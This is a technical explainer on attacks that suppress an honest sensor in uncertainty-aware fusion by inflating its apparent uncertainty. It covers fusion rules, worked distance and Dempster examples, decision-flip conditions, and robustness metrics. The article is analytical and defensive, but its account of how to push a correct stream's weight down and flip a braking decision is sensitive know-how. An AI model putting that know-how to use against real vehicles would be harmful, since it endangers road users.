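# Suppressing an Honest Sensor by Making It Look Uncertain: Attacks on Uncertainty-Aware Fusion

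## How a fusion system decides how much each sensor counts

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. A self-driving car usually carries cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Radar measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera does the opposite, so together they can place a vehicle ahead more precisely than either can alone. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with this example and with a wheeled robot that works out its position from satellite navigation and by counting the turns of its wheels. Satellite signals fade among tall buildings and wheels slip, but a fusion system that treats both sources as uncertain can give less weight to whichever is less reliable at the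 moment.

Uncertainty-aware fusion combines sources by weighting each one according to how reliable it looks on the current input. An attacker who makes an accurate sensor look noisy, unfamiliar or unsure may therefore cause the system to disregard it, even though its data would still have led to the right answer. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, and much of the disagreement is about how systems compute the weights.

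A stream, or modality, is the data from one kind of sensor or source, such as camera, LiDAR, radar, audio or text. A stream's fusion weight is its share of influence on the combined output. Many fusion methods give every stream the same weight or learn one fixed weight for each. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, object that this assumes a stream's quality is stable from one case to the next. In medical diagnosis, they note, a magnetic resonance image may be enough for one patient while another needs a positron emission scan.

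### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Designers can join sensor streams at different stages. Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed data. Mid-level fusion passes each stream through its own network and merges the resulting features, the network's internal numerical description of the input. Late fusion combines the complete answers produced from each stream, such as class labels or lists of detected objects. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) sorts camera–LiDAR detectors for driving in this way. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does the same for camera–radar systems developed since 2019 and finds that most recent ones use mid-level fusion. The boundaries are loose. For example, the 2026 study classifies a model that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders as late fusion, though many would call it mid-level.

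The stage at which a system fuses its sensor streams matters because reliability is easiest to estimate for a stream that makes its own predictions. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, chose late fusion partly for this reason, since existing methods estimate uncertainty from the objects a detector proposes. Only late fusion also lets one check directly whether a single stream was right, because early fusion produces no separate prediction for each stream.

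### Where a reliability figure comes from

The simplest source of an uncertainty estimate is the classifier's output. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Entropy takes almost no extra computation. But it can be misleading because the softmax function, which most classifiers use to turn raw scores into probabilities, often gives wrong answers high confidence, as Han and colleagues point out.

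Other methods estimate uncertainty from how much the answer varies. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measures how much the answers differ. An ensemble compares the answers of several networks trained from different random starting values. Lou and colleagues chose dropout because an ensemble takes too much memory for their purpose. They also had the network predict a variance for its own output, which captures noise in the data, whereas disagreement between runs captures what the model has not learned.

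A third family of methods measures how far an input's features are from typical features in the training data. A large distance marks the input as out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Evidential methods instead have the network output an amount of evidence for each class, and low total evidence means high uncertainty. These methods need only one run of the network.

Some scores used in fusion are computed without the classifier. *Fingerprint Image-Quality Estimation and its Application to Multialgorithm Verification* (2022) computes a hand-designed quality score from the fingerprint image, based on noise, blur and lack of structure, and uses it to adjust the fusion.

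Finally, a designer can use a learned gate, a small network that outputs the weights directly. The gate in *VLMFusionOcc3D* (2026) learns from weather labels during training to favour LiDAR in low visibility and cameras in clear conditions. *RAF* (2026) predicts a map of reliability across the image instead of assigning a single number to the whole sensor, because bad weather degrades some parts of an image more than others. Its training includes an explicit signal about which regions the weather has degraded.

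These figures measure different things. Entropy and dropout describe the model's behaviour, a hand-made score describes the signal, and distance describes how the input relates to past data. An alteration that changes one of them may not change another. Equal numbers from two sensors also do not imply equal reliability. Lou and colleagues found that in dense fog the uncertainty of the camera's false detections rose sharply, at least for the object's position, while the corresponding LiDAR figure fell slightly. The two figures also had different numerical ranges, partly because the camera system draws two-dimensional boxes around objects and the LiDAR system draws three-dimensional ones.

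### Three fusion rules

Once each stream has a reliability figure, the system needs a rule for turning those figures into influence over the fused result. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides late fusion into naive rules such as averaging and voting, learned rules, and rules that rely on confidence. The three rules described below all set each stream's influence by how reliable it appears.

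**Inverse-variance weighting** is the oldest of them and applies when two sensors measure the same quantity. Let the readings be z₁ and z₂, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) errors of variance σ₁² and σ₂². The best combined estimate is

μ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

The variance of the combined estimate, σ², satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², so it is smaller than either sensor's own variance. Even a poor sensor therefore helps a little, as long as the system assigns it the correct variance. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking a changing quantity, applies the same principle at every time step. The weights do not depend on the readings z₁ and z₂, so a sensor loses influence when the system assigns it a larger variance, even if its reading has not changed.

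**Dempster's rule** combines opinions about which of several classes is correct. Han and colleagues use it in Trusted Multi-View Classification, where each stream's network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of C classes. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the stream gets a belief mass for each class and one uncertainty mass:

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = C / S.

The masses add up to one. With evidence of 40, 1 and 1 for three classes, u is 3/45, or about 0.07; with almost no evidence for any class, u is close to 1. Now let one stream have belief masses aₖ and uncertainty u_a, and another bₖ and u_b. The fused masses are

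mₖ = (aₖbₖ + aₖu_b + bₖu_a) / (1 − κ) and u = u_a u_b / (1 − κ).

The first term of mₖ is the support that both streams give to class k. The second is the first stream's support for k, weighted by how undecided the second stream is, and the third is the second stream's support, weighted by how undecided the first is. The sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs of different classes, κ, measures how much the streams conflict. Dividing by 1 − κ rescales what is left after the conflicting part is dropped.

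This rule has the same effect as weighting the streams explicitly. If the first stream has no evidence, then u_a = 1, every aₖ is zero and so is κ, and the formula reduces to mₖ = bₖ, so the fused answer is the second stream's answer. Han and colleagues present it as an advantage that the final prediction depends on one stream alone when only that stream has low uncertainty.

**Entropy-weighted pooling** starts from ordinary class probabilities. Each stream m has a distribution pₘ(y) over C classes and receives the weight

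rₘ = 1 − H(pₘ) / log C.

Since the entropy H lies between 0 and log C, the weight lies between 0, for a stream that spreads its probability evenly, and 1, for a stream that is certain. The system then computes

log p(y) = Σ rₘ log pₘ(y) + constant,

which amounts to raising each stream's probabilities to the power rₘ and multiplying them together. A stream with a weight of zero contributes a factor of 1 to every class and so has no effect. Two streams that favour the same class, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.9, receive very different weights.

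Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* to search robot training data for demonstrations that carry the wrong written instruction. They treat each camera view, and the robot's record of its own joint positions, as a separate stream. They weight the streams because any one of them may fail to show the task, for example when the robot's arm blocks a camera. The search runs offline on stored recordings, so the work supports using the formula to handle accidental gaps but provides little evidence about live driving or adversaries.

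### Why designers adopted such rules

The idea of weighting by quality developed in biometrics, the identification of people by physical or behavioural traits. *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (Poh, Bourlai and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Expert Conciliation, a scheme published in 1997 that weighted each matcher by its general accuracy and by its confidence on the current sample. Weighting by quality was meant to handle temporary changes in a person's traits, as when a cold alters the voice or when illness or a sun tan alters the face. Such changes do not help tell people apart, but they affect how reliable a matching score is.

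An early test on real paired data came from Fierrez-Aguilar, Ortega-Garcia and colleagues (2005), in *Discriminative multimodal biometric authentication based on quality measures*, who combined fingerprints with written signatures. They trained one classifier on both traits together and one on each trait alone. At verification the system mixed the results according to quality:

score = β · (score from the better trait alone) + (1 − β) · (score from both traits), where β = (q_high − q_low) / Q_max.

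Here q_high and q_low are the quality values of the two traits and Q_max is the top of the quality scale. The larger the gap in quality, the less the worse trait counted. The equal error rate, the point at which the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, fell from 1.91% to 1.48% on one set of trials and from 1.40% to 1.13% on another, a relative gain of about a fifth in each case. A human expert had graded the fingerprint images, and every signature received the same quality value, so the test shows that good quality labels help but not how to get them automatically. The impostors were people whose fingerprints came closest to the target's and skilled forgers of signatures. The trials covered only attempts to match the target, not attempts to spoil a genuine sample.

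*Quality dependent fusion of intramodal and multimodal biometric experts* (Kittler, Poh and colleagues, 2007) combined six face matchers and one speech matcher, and set each one's influence using raw measures of signal quality instead of confidence values taken from the scores. Fusion with quality measures beat fusion without them. Poh and colleagues later compared 22 fusion systems from seven teams on face, fingerprint and iris data, where image quality varied mainly because the capture device changed. The systems that used automatically derived quality measures performed best under those conditions.

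Driving systems adopted the same reasoning. Lou and colleagues argue that when transient interference makes a sensor highly uncertain, the system should lower that sensor's weight. Their module estimates the uncertainty of each camera and LiDAR detection, passes each sensor's results through a separate network, and uses a gating network to set the weights. They treated this as a defence, including attacks on the sensors among their adverse conditions, alongside fog and snow, and reported gains under attack too. *CRUISE* (2026) extends uncertainty-based weighting to camera, LiDAR and radar together. It condenses each sensor's uncertainty into a score between 0 and 1 and sets the weights from those scores.

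### What an attacker can change

A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to the input under a stated measure of size, for example a limit on how much any pixel's brightness may change. A gradient-based attack uses the model's derivatives to find which small change to each input value most increases some target quantity, applies those changes, and repeats while keeping the total change within the budget.

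The attacks differ in what they change about a stream. Direct corruption makes the stream's own prediction wrong. A suppression attack makes the stream look more uncertain or unusual while leaving its prediction unchanged. The equivalent attack on a single model, without fusion, is an underconfidence attack. A third kind of attack corrupts a stream and also makes it look confident, so that its wrong prediction keeps or gains influence.

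| Attack | The stream's own answer | Its apparent reliability | Effect on fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Stays right | Falls | The system leans on the other stream |
| Direct corruption | Becomes wrong | May fall or may not | The error passes through in proportion to the weight that remains |
| Corruption with false confidence | Becomes wrong | Stays high or rises | The error passes through at a high weight |

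Uncertainty-aware weighting helps against direct corruption when the corruption also makes the stream look unreliable, but not when the corrupted stream still looks confident. Suppression uses the weighting itself, making an honest stream look uncertain so that the system discounts it. This does harm only if the remaining stream is wrong or too weak to support a correct decision alone.

The stream targeted by a suppression attack is called the honest stream because its own prediction is correct before the attack and stays correct during it. Discussions of these attacks sometimes call this stream "clean", which can mislead because the attacker has altered its data, perhaps heavily enough for a person to notice. "Clean" refers only to the model's prediction from that data.

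## How a sensor can lose its vote while its answer stays right

To suppress an honest stream, an attacker has to raise its apparent uncertainty without disturbing its prediction. Call the stream's input x, the attacker's change d, the uncertainty estimate U and the predicted label ŷ. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

maximise U(x + d) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε and ŷ(x + d) = ŷ(x).

The condition on ‖d‖ keeps the change within the perturbation budget, and the condition on ŷ keeps the stream honest. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) imposes only the budget, so its attacker pushes the uncertainty estimate up or down whether or not the prediction changes. The paper classes the upward push as an attack on availability, because downstream software or a human operator would start to disregard the model's output, but it implements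 only the downward push. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) had already required the label to stay the same, and *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) later did too. A suppression attack needs both conditions, because an attack that may also change the label can turn into direct corruption.

Some streams output a number, such as a distance, instead of a label. For these, the condition is that the reading may move by no more than a small tolerance t. Suppose an attack shifts a camera's reading from 20 m to 21 m and cuts the camera's fusion weight to 0.2. The shift adds only 0.2 m to the combined estimate, so almost all of the effect comes through the weight, and it is reasonable to call this suppression.

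### Three ways to raise the uncertainty score

U stands for whatever score the fusion system uses, and the attacker's method depends on that choice.

The most studied method is to flatten the stream's output probabilities. A classifier is usually least confident near its decision boundary, where two classes tie. Galil and El-Yaniv therefore move a correctly classified image towards the boundary and stop before it crosses. Their program takes a step that lowers confidence, checks the label, and tries a smaller step if the label has changed. Obadinma and colleagues shrink the gap between the most probable class and the runner-up, also without changing the label. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, their attack cut one network's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and left its accuracy at 0.881.

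That drop would affect some fusion rules more than others. Suppose the attack splits the probability evenly between two of 100 classes. The entropy is then log 2, only about 15% of the maximum, log 100. A system that weights the stream by its top probability would halve the weight, while the entropy formula that Holk and colleagues use would still give it 0.85. To bring an entropy-based weight close to zero, the attacker has to spread probability over all the classes. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that pushes the output towards a uniform distribution, though its formula does not hold the label fixed.

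An attacker can flatten some models' outputs only so far. The same paper defines the "uncertainty span" as the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach within a given budget. In a two-class problem, entropy peaks exactly at the decision boundary. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, makes the model harder to push across that boundary and therefore harder to push up to the peak. The analysis of 23 such models supports the claim that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates as well as labels. However, the theory also predicts that these models are less confident on ordinary inputs, so an adversarially trained stream would start with a smaller entropy-based weight in fusion than one without this training.

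Systems that estimate uncertainty from several runs or several networks are open to a similar attack. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as well as plain softmax scores. They found that targeting the softmax score sometimes works better than targeting the estimate the system uses. They speculate that this is because the softmax score is directly related to the distance to the decision boundary.

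A different method moves the input's features away from the training data. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe a technique called deterministic uncertainty quantification, in which the network learns a central point for each class, predicts the class with the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. For example, if there is a single feature, with class centres at 0 and 10 and an input at 1, the network predicts the class centred on 0 with an uncertainty of 1. If the attacker moves the input to −4, the nearest centre is still 0, but the uncertainty rises to 4. The other centre is also further away, at 14 units instead of 9, so the choice between the classes is no closer. The label condition therefore hardly constrains this attacker, whereas an attacker who flattens probabilities is always moving towards a label change. Real feature spaces have many dimensions,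 and the attacker can reach only the points that a permitted change to the image produces.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked detectors that reject inputs that look unfamiliar. One of these detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, a feature distance that accounts for the spread of the training features in each direction. In the paper's example, a small change to an image of a stop sign makes the detector reject it as unfamiliar, so the system never takes the action the sign calls for. The attack does not check the classifier's label, so an image it produces counts as suppression only if the classifier still labels it correctly.

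Noise, blur or an obstruction can also trigger a quality check. If the system computes its quality score from the signal itself, as with the hand-designed fingerprint score, the attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the classifier. Holk and colleagues flag a recording as noisy if any stream's reliability is near zero, regardless of which task the system predicts. They compute reliability from the predictions instead of the signal, but here too a correct answer does not protect a stream from the flag.

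This simpler attack gives the attacker less control. Random noise may change the classifier's answer, and an obstruction may remove information the classifier needs. The attack is suppression only when the disturbance is strong enough to trigger the quality check but too weak to make the classifier fail. The width of this range varies with the sensor and the model, and the range does not exist if the classifier fails before the check reacts. A limit on the change to each pixel also describes an obstruction poorly, because an obstruction changes a few pixels completely. Chen and colleagues start from a broader definition, which permits any change that preserves the image's meaning, and then narrow it to small pixel changes for their experiments.

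### A worked example with distances

Suppose an obstacle is 20 m away. A camera correctly puts it at 20 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a corrupted second sensor puts it at 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives the camera a weight of 0.8 and the second sensor a weight of 0.2, so the fused distance is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 m.

Now the attacker raises the camera's standard deviation to 4 m. The camera's reading is still 20 m, but its weight drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so the fused distance becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 m. If the attacker left the weight at 0.8 and changed the reading instead, the reading would have to be 35 m to produce the same fused distance.

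| Situation | Camera | Second sensor | Camera's weight | Fused distance | Fused standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack on the camera | 20 m ± 1 | 40 m ± 2 | 0.8 | 24 m | 0.89 m |
| Suppression of the camera | 20 m ± 4 | 40 m ± 2 | 0.2 | 36 m | 1.79 m |
| Direct corruption of the camera | 35 m ± 1 | 40 m ± 2 | 0.8 | 36 m | 0.89 m |
| Suppression, second sensor correct | 20 m ± 4 | 20 m ± 2 | 0.2 | 20 m | 1.79 m |

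In the last row the second sensor also reads 20 m, so suppressing the camera leaves the answer unchanged and only doubles the fused standard deviation, from 0.89 m to 1.79 m. As long as the camera is right, the fused error equals the second sensor's error times that sensor's weight. Suppression can increase the weight, but this adds error only if the second sensor is wrong.

For the same reason, suppression alone can never push the estimate beyond 40 m, however large the camera's standard deviation becomes, whereas direct corruption has no such limit. The arithmetic does not show which attack is easier, because that depends on how hard it is to quadruple a particular camera's standard deviation compared with moving its reading by 15 m.

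The fused standard deviation is also misleading. In the suppression row, the estimate is wrong by 16 m, about nine times its stated standard deviation of 1.79 m. Inverse-variance weighting calculates that standard deviation from the two sensors' variances alone, so it does not reflect the 20 m disagreement between their readings. A system that relied on it would treat the 36 m estimate as fairly precise.

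### A worked example with Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule produces the same reversal in a classification problem with two classes, A and B, where A is correct. The honest view has a belief of 0.8 in A and an uncertainty of 0.2. The other view has a belief of 0.6 in B and an uncertainty of 0.4.

The conflict between the two views is κ = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the rule divides each product by 1 − κ = 0.52. The fused belief in A is 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.52 = 0.62, and the fused belief in B is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.52 = 0.23. The remaining 0.15 is uncertainty, and the system chooses A.

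If the honest view's belief in A drops to 0.2 and its uncertainty rises to 0.8, the conflict falls to 0.12 and the divisor rises to 0.88. The fused belief is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.88 = 0.09 in A and 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 0.55 in B. The system chooses B, although the honest view still assigns no belief to B.

Under the formulas of Han and colleagues, the attack cut the honest view's evidence for A from 8 units to 0.5, while the other view kept 3 units for B. When each view has evidence for only one class, the fused result is the class with more evidence, so the attacker succeeds as soon as the honest view's evidence drops below 3, which corresponds to a belief of 0.6. The honest view's own probability for A, as Han and colleagues calculate it, falls from (8 + 1)/10 = 0.9 to (0.5 + 1)/2.5 = 0.6, so its answer is still A.

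The attacker has to remove evidence here, because adding evidence for the wrong classes would not raise the uncertainty mass. Han and colleagues give the example of a view with 5 units of evidence for each of three classes. The view cannot separate the classes, yet its uncertainty mass is only 3/18, or about 0.17, because the total evidence is large. An attacker who balanced the classes in this way would weaken the honest view's support for the right answer, but the uncertainty mass would not reflect this.

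If the other view had also favoured A, with a belief of 0.6, the attack would have reduced the fused belief in A from 0.92 to 0.68. The system would still choose A, but it might not act on that choice if its designers had set a minimum belief of, say, 0.8. That would be a failure of availability, the category in which Ledda, Angioni and colleagues place attacks that raise uncertainty.

### When the decision flips

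In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) write late fusion as a weighted sum of each stream's class scores, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They define a stream's confidence margin as its score for the correct class minus its score for a competing class. The fused margin is then the weighted sum of the streams' margins.

Let A be the correct class and B the competitor. The honest stream scores A above B by M₁, and the remaining stream scores B above A by M₂. With weights w₁ and w₂, the fused lead of A over B is

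w₁M₁ − w₂M₂.

B overtakes A when this is negative, which happens when

w₁ / w₂ < M₂ / M₁.

The decision flips when the honest stream's weight times its margin falls below the other stream's weight times its margin. If the honest stream's margin is twice the other's, the decision flips once its weight falls below half of the other's weight.

If the remaining stream is right, its margin also favours A, so both terms are positive and no choice of weights can put B ahead. With more than two classes, the same comparison applies to each wrong class separately, so the fused answer can flip only if the remaining stream scores at least one wrong class above the correct one. The class that wins need not be the remaining stream's first choice.

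A decision based on a distance works the same way. Suppose a car brakes if the fused distance is below 30 m. In the example above, the camera's reading is 10 m below this threshold and the second sensor's is 10 m above it. The car no longer brakes once the camera's weight falls below the second sensor's, which happens when the camera's standard deviation exceeds 2 m, so the attacker does not need to raise it to 4 m.

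The inequality also separates two effects that an experiment can easily confuse. Flattening the honest stream's probabilities lowers w₁, but it also shrinks M₁, and the smaller margin would hurt a system with fixed, equal weights too. When two streams disagree over two classes, the more confident one wins with equal weights. Entropy weighting gives that stream more weight, so it still wins, and the weighting never changes which class is chosen. In this setting, replacing entropy-weighted pooling with a plain product of the probabilities would leave the system just as exposed to flattening.

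With more classes, the weighting itself can cause the error. Suppose there are ten classes and that, after an attack, the honest stream gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.02 and each of the other eight classes 0.06. The remaining stream gives B 0.90, A 0.09 and each of the others 0.00125. In log probability, the honest stream favors A over B by 3.22, while the remaining stream favors B over A by only 2.30, so A wins if the weights are equal. But the honest stream has spread almost half of its probability over classes other than A and B, so its entropy is high and its weight is only 0.23, against 0.84 for the remaining stream. The ratio of the weights is 0.27, below the 0.72 that A needs to win, so B wins.

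An attack can isolate the effect of the weighting even more cleanly by moving features away from the training data or triggering a signal-quality check, since either can lower w₁ while leaving M₁ largely unchanged. A fair test of a suppression attack should therefore run the same attacked input through a version of the system with fixed weights. If that version also fails, the attack would have succeeded without uncertainty-aware fusion.

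Gong and colleagues also use margins to prove a minimum size for any input change that can flip the fused decision. The numerator of their bound is w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the margins of the two streams in favour of the correct class. When the remaining stream is wrong, ξ₂ is negative, and the bound shrinks to zero at exactly the point where the decision flips. The derivation uses the same weights for the original and altered inputs, which is accurate for static fusion. Where the weights depend on the input, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes them, even though the paper also applies its training method to dynamic fusion.

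### Soft weights and hard cut-offs

The rules so far discount a stream gradually. A system can also drop any stream that fails a threshold. Galil and El-Yaniv describe this for a single model as a selection function, which accepts a prediction if its confidence score exceeds a chosen value and otherwise abstains. The detectors that Chen and colleagues attacked work similarly but use familiarity instead of confidence.

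In the earlier example, with the camera at 20 m and the second sensor at 40 m, the two designs respond differently to the same attack. One uses inverse-variance weighting. The other keeps the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but discards the camera once its standard deviation exceeds 3 m.

| Camera's standard deviation | Fused distance, soft weighting | Fused distance, cut-off above 3 m |
|---|---|---|
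| 1 m | 24 m | 24 m |
| 2 m | 30 m | 24 m |
| 3 m | 33.8 m | 24 m |
| 4 m | 36 m | 40 m |
| 10 m | 39.2 m | 40 m |

With soft weighting, any increase in the camera's reported uncertainty helps the attacker, though the gains shrink as the camera's weight approaches zero. With a cut-off, an attack has no effect until the uncertainty crosses the threshold, and then the system ignores the camera completely. Which design is safer depends on whether the attacker can push the uncertainty that far. Many real systems combine the two, so the camera loses weight gradually up to the threshold, where the system drops it and the fused result jumps.

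Galil and El-Yaniv note that users often set the threshold to obtain a desired coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers. A threshold that gives 80% coverage rejects one normal input in five. Some of the accepted inputs will lie just above the threshold, and an attacker can push those below it with a very small change.

Kalman filters often use both kinds of discounting at once. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied how a self-driving car works out its position by combining satellite positioning, LiDAR matched against a stored map, and inertial sensors. Before the filter weights a new measurement by its uncertainty, a chi-squared test divides the squared difference between the measurement and the current estimate by the sum of their variances. If the result is above a threshold, usually 3.841, the test treats the measurement as an outlier, and the filter may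 discard it or use only part of it.

Such a test would have helped in the distance example. Take the camera's 20 m as the current estimate and the second sensor's 40 m as the new measurement. When the camera's standard deviation is 1 m, the test value is 400 / (1 + 4) = 80, and the filter rejects the second sensor. After the attack raises the camera's standard deviation to 4 m, the value is 400 / (16 + 4) = 20, still far above the threshold of 3.841. The filter would accept the 40 m reading only if the attacker raised the standard deviation to about 10 m. The test makes suppression harder because it compares the readings with each other, which inverse-variance weighting does not do.

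The same test can also reject an honest sensor, because a correct measurement looks like an outlier once the filter's current estimate is wrong. Shen and colleagues fed false satellite positions to the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, a production driving system. In a few cases the position error grew exponentially, the false source came to dominate the filter's estimate, and the filter then rejected its other sources as outliers, which they call a take-over effect. The attacker did not alter the LiDAR data or its stated uncertainty, so this is not suppression in the strict sense, but the filter still rejected the honest LiDAR position.

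### How the remaining stream comes to be wrong

A suppression attack thus succeeds only if a remaining stream is wrong at the location the attacker is targeting. This can happen in several ways, which place very different demands on the attacker.

The attacker may corrupt the other sensor with a second attack. This gives the attacker the most control over timing, but it requires access to two sensors, or to one channel that affects both. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries (2022)* found that a worst-case input to one stream can outweigh the others in standard fusion models, even when several unaltered streams could support the correct prediction. Against such a model, corrupting one stream may be enough, without suppressing another.

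Suppressing an honest sensor helps an attacker when the corrupted sensor cannot control the fused result by itself. In the distance example, an attacker who leaves the camera alone would have to push the second sensor's reading to 100 m to get a fused distance of 36 m. With the camera suppressed, a reading of 40 m is enough, and it is much less likely to fail a plausibility check. There is little direct evidence on attacks that combine suppression with a corrupted reading. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* attacks the camera or the radar but never both, so that it can trace how each disturbance passes through the model.

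The attacker may instead wait until the remaining stream fails naturally. Shen and colleagues point out that satellite positioning degrades when signals reach the receiver by several paths, and that LiDAR matching suffers in rain and fog. In a real driving record, 71% of even the strongest possible attacks moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm, while driving off the road required more than 90 cm. The take-over effect appeared only when the filter's confidence was already relatively low because of sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms. Those periods were unpredictable, so an attacker who depends on them needs a way to recognise them or enough time to wait.

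Sometimes the remaining stream has a persistent weakness, so the attacker doesn't need a second attack or a chance failure. A LiDAR system that matches against an outdated map will be wrong at the same place every day. Holk and colleagues observe that a robot's record of its own joint positions gives little information about tasks that differ mainly in the state of an object. If the cameras lose their weight in such a task, even a precise joint record cannot replace them.

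Training can also produce weaknesses of this kind. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference (2024)* argues that models tend to rely on one preferred stream, which hinders the development of the others and leaves them with narrower margins. If an attacker suppresses the preferred stream, the system falls back on the part of the model that training developed least. Training the weaker stream to imitate the stronger one does not reliably fix this. Gong and colleagues examined samples that a weak video stream had classified correctly and a dominant audio stream had not. After they trained the video stream to match the audio stream's outputs, it began to misclassify those samples too. This removes the disagreement that suppression exploits, but only because both streams now make the same mistake.

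A third correct sensor reduces the damage. If the distance example includes another sensor that reads 20 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, suppressing the camera moves the fused distance from 23.3 m to 28.9 m, compared with 36 m when there are only two sensors. In general, for the attack to succeed, the weighted margins of all the wrong streams have to exceed those of all the right ones, so each additional independent sensor adds another stream for the attacker to suppress or corrupt.

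A weakness of Galil and El-Yaniv's method, which they acknowledge, is that the attacker must know each input's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. An attacker on a fused system must also know when the remaining stream is wrong and by how much. Constantly raising the honest stream's uncertainty avoids that requirement, but whenever the remaining stream is right, the system loses only precision or confidence, and the attacker has exposed the interference for little gain.

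## The case that suppression is a threat of its own

Security researchers often sort attacks by whether they damage integrity or availability. An integrity attack makes a system give wrong answers that people accept, while an availability attack stops people from using the system. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues applied this division to uncertainty estimates. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate, so users trust wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs, and the group classes it as an attack on integrity. An underconfidence attack raises the estimate, and they class it as an attack on availability.

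The group's experiments covered only overconfidence because, like ordinary adversarial attacks, it violates integrity. In their follow-up paper, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues illustrate the harm of underconfidence with a hospital. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every patient's data could overload the hospital with unnecessary analyses. That is harmful, but the model's diagnoses may still be right, and a doctor who sets one aside will look for more evidence.

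The case for treating suppression as a separate threat is that fusion removes this safeguard. When a single model becomes unsure, the decision goes to a person, a slower check or nobody at all. A fused system instead relies on the remaining stream. If that stream is wrong by a wide enough margin to meet the flip condition, the system acts on a wrong answer. An attack that only reduces the honest stream's availability can therefore compromise the integrity of the combined decision.

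The distance example shows that underconfidence and overconfidence attacks can have the same effect once a system normalises its weights. Raising the camera's standard deviation from 1 m to 4 m, an underconfidence attack, cut its weight to 0.2 and moved the fused distance to 36 m. An overconfidence attack that instead lowers the faulty second sensor's standard deviation from 2 m to 0.5 m produces the same weight and fused distance. A car that brakes according to the fused distance would behave identically in both cases. A designer who guards only against overconfidence has therefore protected only one of the two standard deviations that set the weight. The fused standard deviation does differ, at 1.79 m in the first case and 0.45 m in the second.

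Some designs may also let an attacker suppress only part of a sensor's data. *CRUISE* gives each sensor an overall weight and gives less weight to the regions of its feature map where uncertainty is high. In principle, an attacker could make only the region around one obstacle look unreliable while the sensor as a whole still seemed healthy. This is an inference from the design. *CRUISE* also uses the variance between sensors to set its weights, which might limit the effect.

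### How a robustness score can reward suppression

Some classifiers can decline to answer (usually written ⊥). The standard measure of robustness counts an error whenever a permitted change to the input produces anything other than the correct label, including a refusal to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) uses a more lenient measure, the robust risk with detection, under which a classifier may reject altered inputs without penalty but must still classify unaltered inputs correctly. This rules out a defence that rejects everything.

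Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, write the measure out. A classifier f makes an error on an input x with correct label y if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ within distance ε of x.

An attacker could alter a camera's image of a stop sign so that "stop" is still the classifier's most probable label, but its confidence falls below the threshold and it returns ⊥. This formula doesn't count that as an error, so the camera's robustness score stays perfect even if the car then relies on an outdated map that shows no stop sign and drives on.

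Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found a case of such scoring on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A method called CCAT, which rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence, reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. But for 99.30% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, a twentieth of that limit, was enough to make CCAT reject the image. A classifier could have been expected to get these slightly altered images right.

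They propose penalizing rejection, with a penalty that never rises as the change gets larger. In one version, the penalty falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the full budget. The penalty for rejecting a change of 0.02 under a budget of 0.4 is then 0.95, so CCAT's average loss would be at least 0.94, compared with an error of 0.245 under the lenient measure.

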